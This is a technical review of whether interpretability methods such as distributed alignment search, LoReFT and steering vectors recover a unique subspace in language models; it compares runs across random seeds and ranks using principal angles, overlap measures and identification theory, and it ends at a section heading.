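# Whether intervention training recovers a unique subspace: non-identifiability across seeds, ranks, layers and training data

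## How a subspace is learned by intervention

Several methods in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, work by intervention. An investigator edits some of the numbers inside a running language model, observes how the output changes, and uses an optimiser to search for an edit that changes it in a chosen way. This search produces a small subspace, a few directions among the thousands along which the model's internal vectors can differ. Investigators commonly assume that this subspace is where the model represents some concept, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

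Calling a learned subspace "the place" where a model represents a concept assumes that there is only one. The search for it starts from random numbers and depends on several other choices. If a second search in the same model led to a different subspace that worked just as well, there would be little reason to call either one the model's representation of the concept.

### Hidden states, directions and subspaces

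A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers updates these vectors in turn, with each layer adding its result to the vector it received. This running sum is usually called the residual stream, as in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The vector at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, written h. It has D numbers, where D is 3,840 in the version of Google's Gemma 4 that *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studies.

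A direction is a vector d of length one. The number dᵀh measures how far h extends along d. A set of k directions at right angles to one another spans a subspace of k dimensions, and k is the subspace's rank. These directions are the columns of a matrix P with D rows. The vector Pᵀh lists the k coordinates of h inside the subspace, and PPᵀh is the part of h that lies in it. The matrix PPᵀ is the projector, and the part of h that it removes, h − PPᵀh, is at right angles to the subspace.

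A concept may be spread over many of the D numbers, which is why we look for directions instead of examining each number separately. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network of two hidden units that computes the logical AND of two inputs. The network's first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs, and copying one unit from another run does not copy one input. Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that each hold exactly one input. The wider assumption that concepts correspond to linear subspaces is called the linear representation hypothesis.

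### One interchange intervention, step by step

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark built on grammar, uses sentence pairs such as "The author near the senators", which takes "is", and "The authors near the senators", which takes "are". The noun nearest the verb is plural in both, so agreeing with it would give the wrong verb for the first sentence. An interchange intervention on this pair can use the first sentence as the base and the second as the source.

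1. Run the model on the source sentence and store the hidden state h_s at a chosen layer and token, say halfway up the network at "senators".
2. Run the model on the base sentence up to the same layer and token, where it arrives at the state h_b.
3. Replace h_b, or a part of it, with the corresponding part of h_s.
4. Let the remaining layers compute on the edited state, and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are".

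If the model now prefers "are" after a sentence about one author, the copied numbers carried information about the subject that later layers use. Copying all of h_s is called whole-state patching. It requires no training, but it is imprecise because it moves everything that differs between the two runs at that spot.

An arithmetic example from *MIB* (2025), another benchmark for interpretability methods, shows why an investigator would copy only part of the source run into the base run. The base is "17+25=" and the source is "30+47=". Suppose the model adds column by column and keeps a separate record of whether the units column carries a one. The units column carries a one in the base (7 + 5 = 12) but not in the source. Copying only that record should produce 32, which is the answer to neither sum. Copying everything would give 77, the source's answer.

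The edit that copies only a subspace is

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

The edited state has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and keeps the base's coordinates orthogonal to it. For example, with D = 2, let h_b = (1, 2), h_s = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The difference h_s − h_b = (2, −1) has a component of 0.4 along d, so the edited state is (1, 2) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 2.32). Its coordinate along d is 2.6, the same as that of h_s. Its coordinate along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is −0.4, the same as that of h_b. When k = D, the projector is the identity and the edit is whole-state patching.

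### How DAS trains the subspace, and how IIA scores it

The effect of the swap depends on the choice of P. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed finding P by gradient descent, a method they named distributed alignment search (DAS). Earlier work had tried out groups of neurons by brute force. DAS needs a hypothesis about the task, written as a small causal model with variables that a person can name, such as "carry" or "number of the subject". For each pair of base and source, the hypothesis determines the counterfactual target, which is what the output should be after the swap ("are" in the first example, 32 in the second).

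The model's weights stay frozen throughout. P starts out random. For a batch of pairs the program makes the edit, runs the remaining layers and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(target). The loss is zero if the edited run gives the target a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Backpropagation through the frozen layers then shows how each entry of P should change to lower the loss. The optimiser takes a small step that way, keeping the columns of P at right angles and of length one, and moves on to the next batch. (The original version trains a full D-by-D rotation and swaps the first k coordinates of the rotated state, which comes to the same edit.)

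These training runs are small. Arora and colleagues fit a single direction at each layer and each region of the sentence, using 400 pairs. One of their models, Pythia-1b, has hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so each direction has about five times as many entries as there are training pairs. The loss depends only on the model's output, with no term for whether the model ordinarily uses the subspace or whether another would work equally well.

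The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. The strictness of the score depends on what counts as giving that output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, count a pair as soon as the edited model prefers the source's answer to the base's, whereas Juan and colleagues count it only if the model writes the complete target number. An IIA of 80% is a much weaker result under the first rule. Arora and colleagues use no threshold and report how far the edit moves the log odds of the two answers.

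DAS does not guarantee a high IIA. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in two versions of a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, using a variant of DAS that also learns the rank. The learned subspaces took up about half of the dimensions, but on held-out problems the interchange produced the exact counterfactual answer in only 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. So when a DAS subspace does generalise to new pairs, that is a real finding about the model, though it is harder to say what kind of finding.

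### LoReFT and steering vectors

DAS has two relatives that also edit hidden states in a frozen model, mostly in order to change its behaviour rather than to explain it. Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT), which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, adapts a model to a task such as answering commonsense questions. Its edit is

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Here R has k orthonormal rows, so it corresponds to Pᵀ. The edit replaces the coordinates Rh with Wh + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are trained along with R. LoReFT computes the new coordinates from the state it is editing, so there is no source run. The training signal is the correct answer to the task, and training involves no hypothesis about an underlying concept.

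Steering is a simpler intervention that replaces h with h + αv, where v is a fixed vector and the number α sets the strength. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* obtains v by having the model write text under two opposed prompts, one asking for an evil persona and one for a harmless persona, and subtracting the average hidden state of the second from that of the first. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) describes steering vectors learned by gradient descent.

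| Edit | Formula | New values along the edited directions | What training fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) | copied from the source run | P |
| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | computed from the state itself | R, W and b |
| Steering | h + αv | the old value plus a constant | v, or nothing if v is a difference of averages |

The difference matters when the base already has the property. If both sentences have plural subjects, h_s and h_b should lie close together along a direction that tracks number, so the DAS edit changes little. A steering vector for "plural" still adds the same amount, and may move the state to values that no ordinary text produces. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats the two kinds of evidence differently for this reason. A successful interchange analysis implies some control over the model, but control through steering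 need not reveal how the model reasons. Even so, all three methods produce a direction or a subspace that someone may want to interpret.

### What the investigator chooses

Before any of this can run, someone has to settle a number of things that the hypothesis leaves open.

The random seed is the number from which a program generates its random draws. It controls where the search starts and the order in which the pairs arrive, while the model's weights are the same in every run. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's code, a single seeded generator draws both the initial direction and the order of the batches. Juan and colleagues train with three seeds and draw the starting subspace at random from within the directions that account for 90% of the variation in the hidden states, which makes the start less random. Researchers often run a few seeds and keep the best. Geiger and colleagues report the best of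 three for each setting, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes comparing three on separate tuning pairs before choosing one. This is a sensible way to get a good score, but a best-of-three score cannot show whether the three runs found the same subspace.

The rank of the subspace also has to be chosen. Arora and colleagues fix it at one because a two-way distinction should need only one direction. Juan and colleagues tried ranks 16, 22 and 32 and chose 22, the smallest that kept at least 90% of the accuracy at rank 32 in all four of their conditions. A different threshold or a finer grid might well have led to a different rank. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) avoids the manual search with a method that learns the rank and the rotation together.

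The edit also needs a layer and a token position. CausalGym trains at every combination and maps the results. Juan and colleagues use a single site, layer 43 of 48 at the last position before the answer, which they describe as a common reference point that need not be the best layer for each condition.

The training pairs and their targets make up the counterfactual dataset. The pairs limit which properties training can separate, because the loss can't be used to distinguish two properties that always change together. Researchers often discard inputs that the model gets wrong, which narrows the dataset further.

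The last choice is the loss, which is usually cross-entropy. Tanyel and Ayvaz also list DAS variants that maximise the difference between two answers' scores or match the source run's whole next-token distribution. They also train with a squared error that measures how far the effect is from a specified size. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the effect grows, while the squared error rises once the effect passes the specified size, so the two losses can lead to different directions even on the same data.

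### From a working edit to a claim about the model

A high IIA shows that, in this model and on pairs like these, replacing these k coordinates changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. It takes a further, interpretive step to conclude that this subspace is where the model represents the concept.

Researchers have routinely taken this step from the start. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a perfect IIA with 256 dimensions at layer 9. They described these dimensions as encoding the relation between two words in the sentences. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* treats high IIA as meaning that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues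 (2026) trained single directions on pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" in one language. They found that the directions also worked in other languages, and concluded that the models have syntactic subspaces shared across languages.

The perfect score in the BERT experiment needs careful interpretation because it was compatible with the subspace representing either the relation between two words or the identity of each word. When Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the subspace, they could split it almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. They concluded that it stored the two words' identities rather than their relation.

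Another warning comes from the control tasks in CausalGym, where Arora and colleagues replaced the correct continuations with arbitrary ones. A sentence calling for "he" now had the target "dog", and one calling for "she" had "give". DAS found directions that produced these words, although nothing in a model's ordinary behaviour links them to a person's gender. In the largest Pythia model tested, subtracting the effect on such controls cut the average DAS score from 9.95 to 2.48. Boguraev and colleagues ran similar controls and found that their directions had clearly less effect on unrelated labels and on other constructions than on the same construction in other languages. This is decent evidence that the directions have something to do with grammar, but it doesn't show whether a different direction at the same site would have passed the same tests.

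DAS does not test whether the subspace it finds is unique. It assumes that each variable in the hypothesis has its own linear subspace, as Laird (2024) notes in *Distributed Alignment Search*, an explainer from the Bau Lab. Each run returns one subspace, even if many others would score equally well. To find out whether others do, an investigator has to train again with one choice changed, such as the seed or rank, and compare the results.

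## When two learned subspaces count as the same

A report that two DAS runs on one model "found the same subspace" could mean three things. The runs could have learned the same matrix P, different matrices whose columns span the same subspace, or different subspaces where edits change the model's output in the same way on every input. Comparing the matrices can make two identical edits look unrelated.

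### Why the individual axes carry no meaning

Let Q be any k-by-k orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or reflection for which QQᵀ is the identity. The columns of PQ are mixtures of the columns of P. They are still orthonormal, they span the same subspace, and the projector does not change:

(PQ)(PQ)ᵀ = PQQᵀPᵀ = PPᵀ.

The DAS edit, h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b), depends on P only through the projector PPᵀ. So for any orthogonal matrix Q, P and PQ give the same edited state for every base, source and model, and therefore the same training loss.

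Matrices with different columns can span the same subspace. In three dimensions, for example, the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the horizontal plane, and so do (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The first columns of these two matrices are at right angles, but both matrices define the same intervention because swapping acts on the whole plane. When k = 1, only the sign of the direction can vary. With D = 768 and k = 8, a matrix with orthonormal columns has 6,108 degrees of freedom, of which 6,080 fix the subspace and 28 only rotate the basis inside it. Any interpretation of "the third DAS direction" depends on those 28.

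Some versions of DAS train the full rotation, as in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. In these versions, rotating the unswapped directions among themselves also leaves the edit unchanged. If a hypothesis has several variables, each with its own block of columns, rotating the columns within a block doesn't change the edit. Mixing columns from two blocks does, because the blocks can take their values from different source runs.

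Investigators can still pick out particular axes by using a criterion from outside the training. Juan and colleagues rotated their 22 columns within the span to order them by alignment with the directions the output layer uses to distinguish the ten digits. They then split the basis into 9 columns that the output layer uses and 13 that it does not. Neither step changed the projector, and the split reflects the output layer as much as the DAS run.

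LoReFT has the same symmetry, provided that R, W and b all rotate together:

h + (QR)ᵀ(QWh + Qb − QRh) = h + RᵀQᵀQ(Wh + b − Rh) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

Q must be orthogonal here because *ReFT* requires the rows of R to be orthonormal. *LoRA* (2021), a fine-tuning method that adds a product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, has no such requirement. Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the product unchanged. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) warns that cosine similarities between the A matrices of different seeds can mislead for this reason, and compares their spans instead.

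A shared span is enough to count two DAS runs as the same, but not two LoReFT runs, which can write different values into the span even when they have the same R. The LoReFT edit can be written as h + Rᵀ(W − R)h + Rᵀb, so it depends on two products, Rᵀ(W − R) and Rᵀb. The spans can even differ while the edit stays the same. If a row of W equals the corresponding row of R and the matching entry of b is zero, the edit leaves that coordinate unchanged. Any other unit vector orthogonal to the remaining rows of R could then replace that row in both matrices without changing the edit. A comparison of two LoReFT runs should therefore include the two products as well as the spans.

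### Principal angles and overlap

Let P₁ and P₂ be orthonormal bases of two subspaces with ranks k₁ and k₂. To find the first principal angle, take one unit vector from each subspace and choose the two so that the angle between them is as small as possible. Then repeat the search among vectors at right angles to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of the matrix P₁ᵀP₂, and rotating either basis does not change them. The overlap is the mean of their squares:

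overlap = ‖P₁ᵀP₂‖²_F / min(k₁, k₂),

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Take the horizontal plane again, and a second plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The planes share one direction, and their other principal angle has a cosine of 0.6. The overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. *LoRA* used this measure to compare fine-tuning runs of rank 8 and rank 64, and two runs of rank 64 with different seeds. Juan and colleagues use it for DAS.

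Because overlap is an average, two planes with an overlap of 0.5 may share one direction and be at right angles in the other, or they may be 45 degrees apart in both. When the ranks differ, an overlap of 1 means only that the larger subspace contains the smaller, so a single direction can overlap perfectly with a 22-dimensional subspace.

A stricter measure is the projector distance, the largest factor by which the difference P₁P₁ᵀ − P₂P₂ᵀ stretches any vector. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, states that for subspaces of equal rank this is the sine of the largest principal angle. If two 22-dimensional subspaces have 21 directions in common and are at right angles in the last, their overlap is 0.95 but their projector distance is 1, the maximum. The overlap is better for summarizing how much two runs share, and the projector distance for checking that nothing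 differs.

### The chance level, and where training starts

An overlap of 0.1 sounds negligible, but whether it is depends on what unrelated subspaces would give. Fix one subspace of rank k₁ and draw a unit vector at random, with all directions in D dimensions equally likely. Its D squared coordinates sum to 1, and by symmetry each has an expected value of 1/D. The expected squared length of its projection onto the fixed subspace is therefore k₁/D. A random subspace of rank k₂ has k₂ such vectors as its basis, so the expected value of ‖P₁ᵀP₂‖²_F is k₁k₂/D, the formula that Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, also give. Dividing by the smaller rank leaves

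chance overlap = max(k₁, k₂)/D.

For k = 8 and D = 768, the overlap expected by chance is 8/768, or about 0.010, so an overlap of 0.1 is ten times the chance level. Because the sum has 64 squared entries, its standard deviation across random pairs is about 18% of the mean, and most pairs fall between 0.007 and 0.014. The spread is much wider at rank one. *SYN-DIGITS* (2026), which compares the answers of simulated and real survey respondents, drew 200 random pairs of single directions with an expected overlap of 0.008, and the middle 90% ranged from 0.000 to 0.030. An overlap of three times the chance level in a single pair of rank-one runs is therefore weak evidence that they learned anything in common.

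Angles between subspaces also need to be compared with the chance level. Fadnavis and colleagues trained a variant of DAS that deletes the subspace instead of swapping it, using questions about the number of days between two dates. They compared the result with the plane from which a linear probe, a regression fitted to the hidden states, could read off the day of the year. The mean principal angle was 88 degrees. Two random planes in 2,304 dimensions have an expected mean angle of 88.3 degrees, so the large angle is not evidence that the model keeps the two subspaces apart.

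All of this assumes that every direction was equally likely at the start, which is often false. Hidden states vary much more along some directions, called the principal components, than along others. If training begins with random subspaces inside the span of m principal components, m replaces D, and two starting subspaces of rank k have an expected overlap of k/m. For k = 8 and m = 100, this is 0.08 before the first training step, about eight times the figure for the full 768 dimensions. Much of that overlap may remain after a short training run.

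Juan and colleagues, whose runs start inside such a span, report a control that shows how much the starting span matters. They measured what share of a DAS basis lies in the nine dimensions that separate the digits at the output. For addition problems in text, the trained subspace had 41.65 times the share expected of a random subspace of the whole hidden state. Untrained subspaces drawn at random within the principal components already had 23.90 times the share expected by chance. So training raised the share by a factor of about 1.7, and most of the 42-fold increase came from where the search began. The similarity between two trained runs should likewise be compared with the similarity between two untrained subspaces drawn by the same rule.

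Even that baseline may be too lenient. If Δ is h_s − h_b and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited state, then the gradient with respect to P for one training pair is (gΔᵀ + Δgᵀ)P, and each of its columns is a combination of g and Δ. A plain gradient step can therefore move the basis only towards directions in which the paired states differ or to which the output responds. Two runs on the same pairs will tend to move towards some of the same directions even if their targets are arbitrary. Training a few runs on shuffled targets would show how much overlap this produces.

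### Comparing the effects of two edits

The overlap gives equal weight to all k directions, although the effect of an edit may come from only a few of them. A direct way to compare effects is to use the subspace from one run on the test pairs of another. Raw accuracy would mix up how well the subspace transfers with how hard the new pairs are. Juan and colleagues therefore rescale it:

recovery = (IIA of the borrowed subspace − IIA of a random subspace) / (IIA of the native subspace − IIA of a random subspace).

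All three accuracies are measured on the same test pairs. The random subspace has the same rank and lies within the principal components of the new condition's states. If the native subspace scores 0.80, the borrowed one 0.65 and the random one 0.05, recovery is (0.65 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.8. A recovery of 0 means the borrowed subspace does only as well as the random one, and a value above 1 means it does better than the native one.

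Recovery can be high when overlap is moderate. The text subspaces for addition and subtraction had an overlap of 0.45, and reusing one operation's subspace for the other recovered 77.3% of the native effect, averaged over text and images. Recovery can also depend on which of the two subspaces is reused, and overlap cannot capture this difference because it is symmetric.

However, this test is nearly uninformative for two runs that differ only in their random seed. Both runs have the same test pairs, so the borrowed subspace has the same accuracy as it did in its own run, and a recovery near 1 means only that both runs worked.

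Such runs need to be compared input by input. An investigator applies both edits to each test pair and checks whether the answers match, how far each edit moved the log odds, and how much the full next-token probabilities differ. The share of matching answers needs a baseline, because two accurate edits must agree fairly often. If both have an IIA of 80%, they succeed or fail together on at least 60% of pairs, and on 68% if their failures are independent.

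Two edits can pass this test perfectly even if their subspaces overlap little. Suppose that swapping a single direction d produces every effect the hypothesis predicts, and that the hidden states of the task's inputs are constant along many other directions. An investigator asks for rank 8 in a model with D = 768. One run returns d with seven of these idle directions, and another returns d with seven different ones at right angles to the first seven. The overlap is 1/8. But h_s − h_b has no component along any idle direction, so both runs add exactly the same vector to every base state. Inputs from another task might vary along the idle directions, and the two edits could then add different vectors.

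Steering vectors provide measured but less conclusive evidence. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) derived two vectors for each of five traits, one from the usual difference of averages and one from the first principal component of the states. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine between them was 0.084, an overlap of 0.007. A classifier's average scores for the two sets of steered text differed by only 0.11 standard deviations.

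For sentiment in the same model, the two vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet the average scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The two interventions may be equivalent, but the averages would also be close if neither vector moved the score much. The vectors could even have different effects on individual prompts and still produce similar averages.

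Two edits can also have equal IIA and still give different answers. Suppose the log odds of the source's answer are −2 in the base runs of two base–source pairs, and an edit succeeds when it raises them above zero. One edit adds 3 on the first pair and 1 on the second, while another adds 1 on the first and 3 on the second. Each edit succeeds on one pair, so both have an IIA of 50%, but their answers differ on both pairs.

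Two edits can lead to the same answer but change the model's output by different amounts. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the last hidden state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on movie reviews. Patching the whole state at that point moves the log odds exactly as much as changing the whole input. Patching along a single DAS direction trained with cross-entropy moved them three times as far on average. Wherever whole-state patching already makes the model prefer the source's answer, both edits count as successes under IIA, so the score doesn't reflect this difference in size.

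### What "identifiable" means

If two runs score equally well but their subspaces differ by every measure above, the next question is whether the evidence could ever have been enough to choose between them. Statisticians call this the problem of identification. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, define it using a set of possibilities, a function λ that gives what an investigator would observe under each possibility, and a function θ that gives what the investigator wants to know. The quantity θ is identifiable at an observation ℓ if θ(S) is the same for every possibility S with λ(S) = ℓ.

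For DAS, the candidates are all rank-k subspaces at one site in a frozen model, and the quantity to identify is the projector onto the subspace. The evidence might be the IIA on a stated distribution of base and source pairs, or the model's complete output after each swap. The subspace is identifiable from a given IIA if exactly one projector achieves it. Complete outputs are stronger evidence than IIA because two subspaces can have the same IIA but produce different outputs on individual pairs. A claim about whether a subspace is identifiable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the evidence.

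The matrix P is never identifiable for k above 1, because PQ produces the same outputs. Statisticians deal with such cases by grouping indistinguishable parameters into an equivalence class and asking whether the class is unique, a construction that *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) sets out. For DAS that class is the span, and the grouping loses no information because no interchange, on any input, could distinguish P from PQ. The idle directions in the rank-8 example, however, count as a real failure of identification, since the two subspaces could produce different outputs on new inputs.

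Part of a subspace may be identified even when the whole is not. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) gives the general criterion that a quantity is identified exactly when it has the same value in every possibility that would generate the same data. In the rank-8 example, the projector is not identified, but the direction d is identified if every successful subspace contains it.

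Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, brought this vocabulary to interpretability. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard, such as a perfect IIA. They also count the same algorithm in two different subspaces as two incompatible explanations, because each implies a different route from input to output. In one example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every subset of neurons. Several subsets matched the same algorithm with an IIA of 1. The network is tiny compared with a language model, but the search was exhaustive, so the result can't be an artefact of an optimiser.

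Venkatesh and Kurapath call two steering vectors equivalent only if they give the same output for every prompt and every steering strength. A vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled versions of it, is equivalent to it. But they compare vectors by average classifier scores, which is a much weaker test than their definition requires.

### Non-identifiability is not instability

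Non-identifiability means that several solutions fit the evidence, while instability means that repeated training runs return different solutions. Basse and Bojinov recount that the economist Tjalling Koopmans made a similar distinction in 1949, between limits that remain even with infinitely many observations and errors that come from having too few.

Suppose that all we know about two numbers a and b is that they sum to 2. More evidence about their sum cannot determine a. If we minimise (a + b − 2)² by gradient descent, each step changes a and b by the same amount, so a search that starts at (0, 0) always ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5). A fixed start therefore gives the same answer on every run even though a and b are not identifiable, and the answer varies between runs only when the starts are random.

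DAS runs that all start from the leading principal components and take the batches in the same order will match, whether or not other subspaces fit equally well. Runs from random starts are a better test, though they still share an optimiser and a rule for choosing the start. Fadnavis and colleagues describe their four-dimensional solution as unique because runs with different seeds agreed closely. That agreement is good evidence of stability, but it is evidence of uniqueness only to the extent that the runs could have reached a different solution if one existed.

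When a learned direction is identifiable but unstable, the cause is typically that two directions have nearly equal effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, the average effect of swapping one direction d is dᵀMd, where the symmetric matrix M depends on how the paired states differ and how strongly the output responds to each direction. The eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue has the largest average effect. If that eigenvalue is even slightly above the second, this direction is unique apart from its sign. But M is estimated from a finite set of pairs, and when the two eigenvalues are close, small errors in the estimate can rotate the top eigenvector a long way.

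Suppose M has eigenvalues 1 and 0.99 along two axes, and sampling error adds 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries. The top eigenvector turns by 32 degrees. With eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, the same error turns it by about one degree. In the first case, two runs trained on different samples of pairs could disagree substantially, even though unlimited data would determine a single direction.

In the setting that *VoirDire* analyses, noise of size ρ disturbs a subspace whose weakest signal has strength λ. If λ exceeds 2ρ, the projector distance between the true and estimated subspaces is at most 2ρ/λ. The largest principal angle is therefore at most about 12 degrees when λ is 10ρ, and about 53 degrees when λ is 2.5ρ. *Does LeWorldModel Preserve Local Action Geometry?* (2026) compares the leading directions of a learned world model with those of its environment. To handle nearly equal eigenvalues,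 it summarises angles only where the gap between eigenvalues is large enough.

Training runs can also return different subspaces when only one is best, because the optimiser stops too early or settles in a poor local minimum. Held-out loss usually reveals this, since the failed run scores worse. If runs disagree because two subspaces have nearly equal loss, the disagreement should shrink as the number of training pairs grows. If two subspaces still overlap little after much more data and longer training, and their edits agree input by input on held-out pairs, non-identifiability is the likelier explanation.

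## What changes with the random seed and the rank

Changing only the seed is the most direct test of whether a DAS subspace is unique, because the model, the site, the training pairs and the loss all stay the same. At least five studies have repeated the same DAS training with several seeds, but only three compare the resulting subspaces. The other two, Geiger and colleagues' study and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used the repeated runs only to pick the most accurate one, which does not test whether the subspace recurs.

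### Three seeds in an arithmetic task

Juan and colleagues gave the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 addition and subtraction problems with numbers from 0 to 99, either as text or as an image of the same expression. For each of the four conditions, they trained a rank-22 subspace at layer 43 with each of three seeds. Each run used up to 4,096 pairs of expressions that the model answers correctly. Averaged over seeds, IIA was 0.83 for text addition, 0.86 for text subtraction, 0.75 for image addition and 0.69 for image subtraction.

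The seeds worked about equally well, with the strongest and weakest within 6% of each other in every condition. We can infer this from the recoveries when one borrowed subspace is scored against three native ones. Only the denominator, the native effect, changes, so the ratios between the recoveries show how much the native effects differ.

Subspaces trained identically except for the random seed overlap more with each other than the text subspaces for addition and subtraction do (0.45). The three runs start inside the span of the same principal components, so 0.006, the chance level for random subspaces of the whole hidden state, is the wrong baseline for their overlap.

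The study's control with untrained subspaces gives an upper bound on the size of that span for text addition. A random direction within the span has, on average, 23.90 × 9/3,840 = 0.056 of its squared length in the nine dimensions that separate the digits at the output. These shares can sum to at most nine over an orthonormal basis of the span, so the span has at most 9/0.056, or about 160, dimensions. Two untrained starting subspaces therefore have an expected overlap of at least 22/160, or 0.14, and more if the span is smaller. The seeds probably agree by more than their shared start explains, but a good part of the overlap may have existed before training.

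Some evidence also suggests that runs with different seeds found different subspaces. Two of the text-addition runs had effects on text that differed by less than 1%, but on image addition one recovered about 25% of the native effect and the other about 34%. A standard run has the model write out its answer on 128 test pairs, and the difference amounts to roughly nine of them, so some of it may be noise. However, the text-subtraction runs differed by a similar amount, recovering from about 51% to 61% on images.

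Juan and colleagues repeated the experiment in Ministral-3-14B, using rank 32 at layer 37 of 40 and again three seeds. IIA was much lower, averaging between 0.30 and 0.40 across the four conditions. Within each condition, the seeds differed by at most 0.04, or five test pairs. For this model, they report accuracy by seed but do not report the overlap between seeds. They decline to call the subspace the "unique or fully sufficient causal state" for the answer.

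### Single directions at the last hidden state

The closest agreement between seeds comes from a simpler setting. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the readout, the last hidden state before the output, on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Not every task suited every model, which left 1,168 task-model pairs. For each pair, they drew three starting directions at random from the whole hidden state and gave each run its own batch order.

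After one pass through the training pairs, the median absolute cosine between the runs trained with cross-entropy was 0.979. After ten passes it was 0.995, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.99. Two random directions in a model with 896-dimensional states typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the agreement between runs cannot come from their starting directions. Optimising the same loss from a starting point unrelated to the seeds, the top eigenvector of the matrix M that describes average effects, also gave nearly the same direction. In each of the fourteen models, the median cosine between this result and the DAS direction was at least 0.986.

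We would expect this agreement from their theory. In a task with two possible answers, the output responds to almost the same direction of the last hidden state on every pair. M then has at most one positive eigenvalue, so no second direction comes close to the best one. At intermediate layers, the rest of the network can respond to different directions on different inputs, and the gap between the best direction and the next may be much smaller. The result is therefore strong evidence of uniqueness at the readout, but little evidence of uniqueness at layer 10 or 20.

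Even there, one of the three runs trained more slowly than the others. On a sentiment task in Pythia-160m, the three directions after one pass moved the log odds by 1.47, 1.38 and 0.15 times the effect of changing the whole input. After ten passes their average was 2.10, the largest effect that a separate search could find. The third run had been undertrained and had not found an alternative solution. An investigator who compared only the directions after one pass, and not their effects, could have mistaken this for non-identifiability.

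### Five seeds in a date task

For their date questions, Fadnavis and colleagues trained a rank-4 subspace at layer 1 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B from five seeds. The intervention deleted the subspace instead of swapping it. The model answered 42% of the test questions correctly without the deletion and between 0% and 2% with it, depending on the seed.

They report canonical correlations between the seeds' bases above 0.94 in one place and above 0.85 in another. These correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces. If the lower figure holds for the average of the four cosines, the overlap is at least 0.72, while chance would give 4/2,304, or about 0.002. The five runs clearly found much the same subspace.

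It is less clear what the seeds agreed on. Deleting the subspace raised the negative log probability of the right answer by 69. If the model had forgotten the dates and guessed evenly among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens, that value would be about 12.5 per token. The training loss rewarded damage without limit, so the seeds may agree on the most effective way to disrupt the output, which need not be where the model stores the duration. The damage was at least fairly specific, since accuracy fell 12.6 times as much on date questions as it did on average across 240 prompts about other things.

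| Study | Model and site | Rank | Seeds | Scores across seeds | Agreement between subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juan and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B, layer 43 of 48 | 22 | 3 | effects within 6% | overlap above 0.45 |
| Juan and colleagues | Ministral-3-14B, layer 37 of 40 | 32 | 3 | IIA within 0.04 | none reported |
| Tanyel and Ayvaz | fourteen models, last hidden state | 1 | 3 | one run far behind after one pass | median cosine 0.995 after ten passes |
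| Fadnavis and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 1 | 4 | 5 | 0–2% accuracy after deletion | correlations above 0.85 or 0.94 |

The overlap is highest at rank one and seems lower at higher ranks. The studies in the table differ in too many other ways to show that rank is the cause, but there are good reasons to expect a connection.

### When the rank is too small

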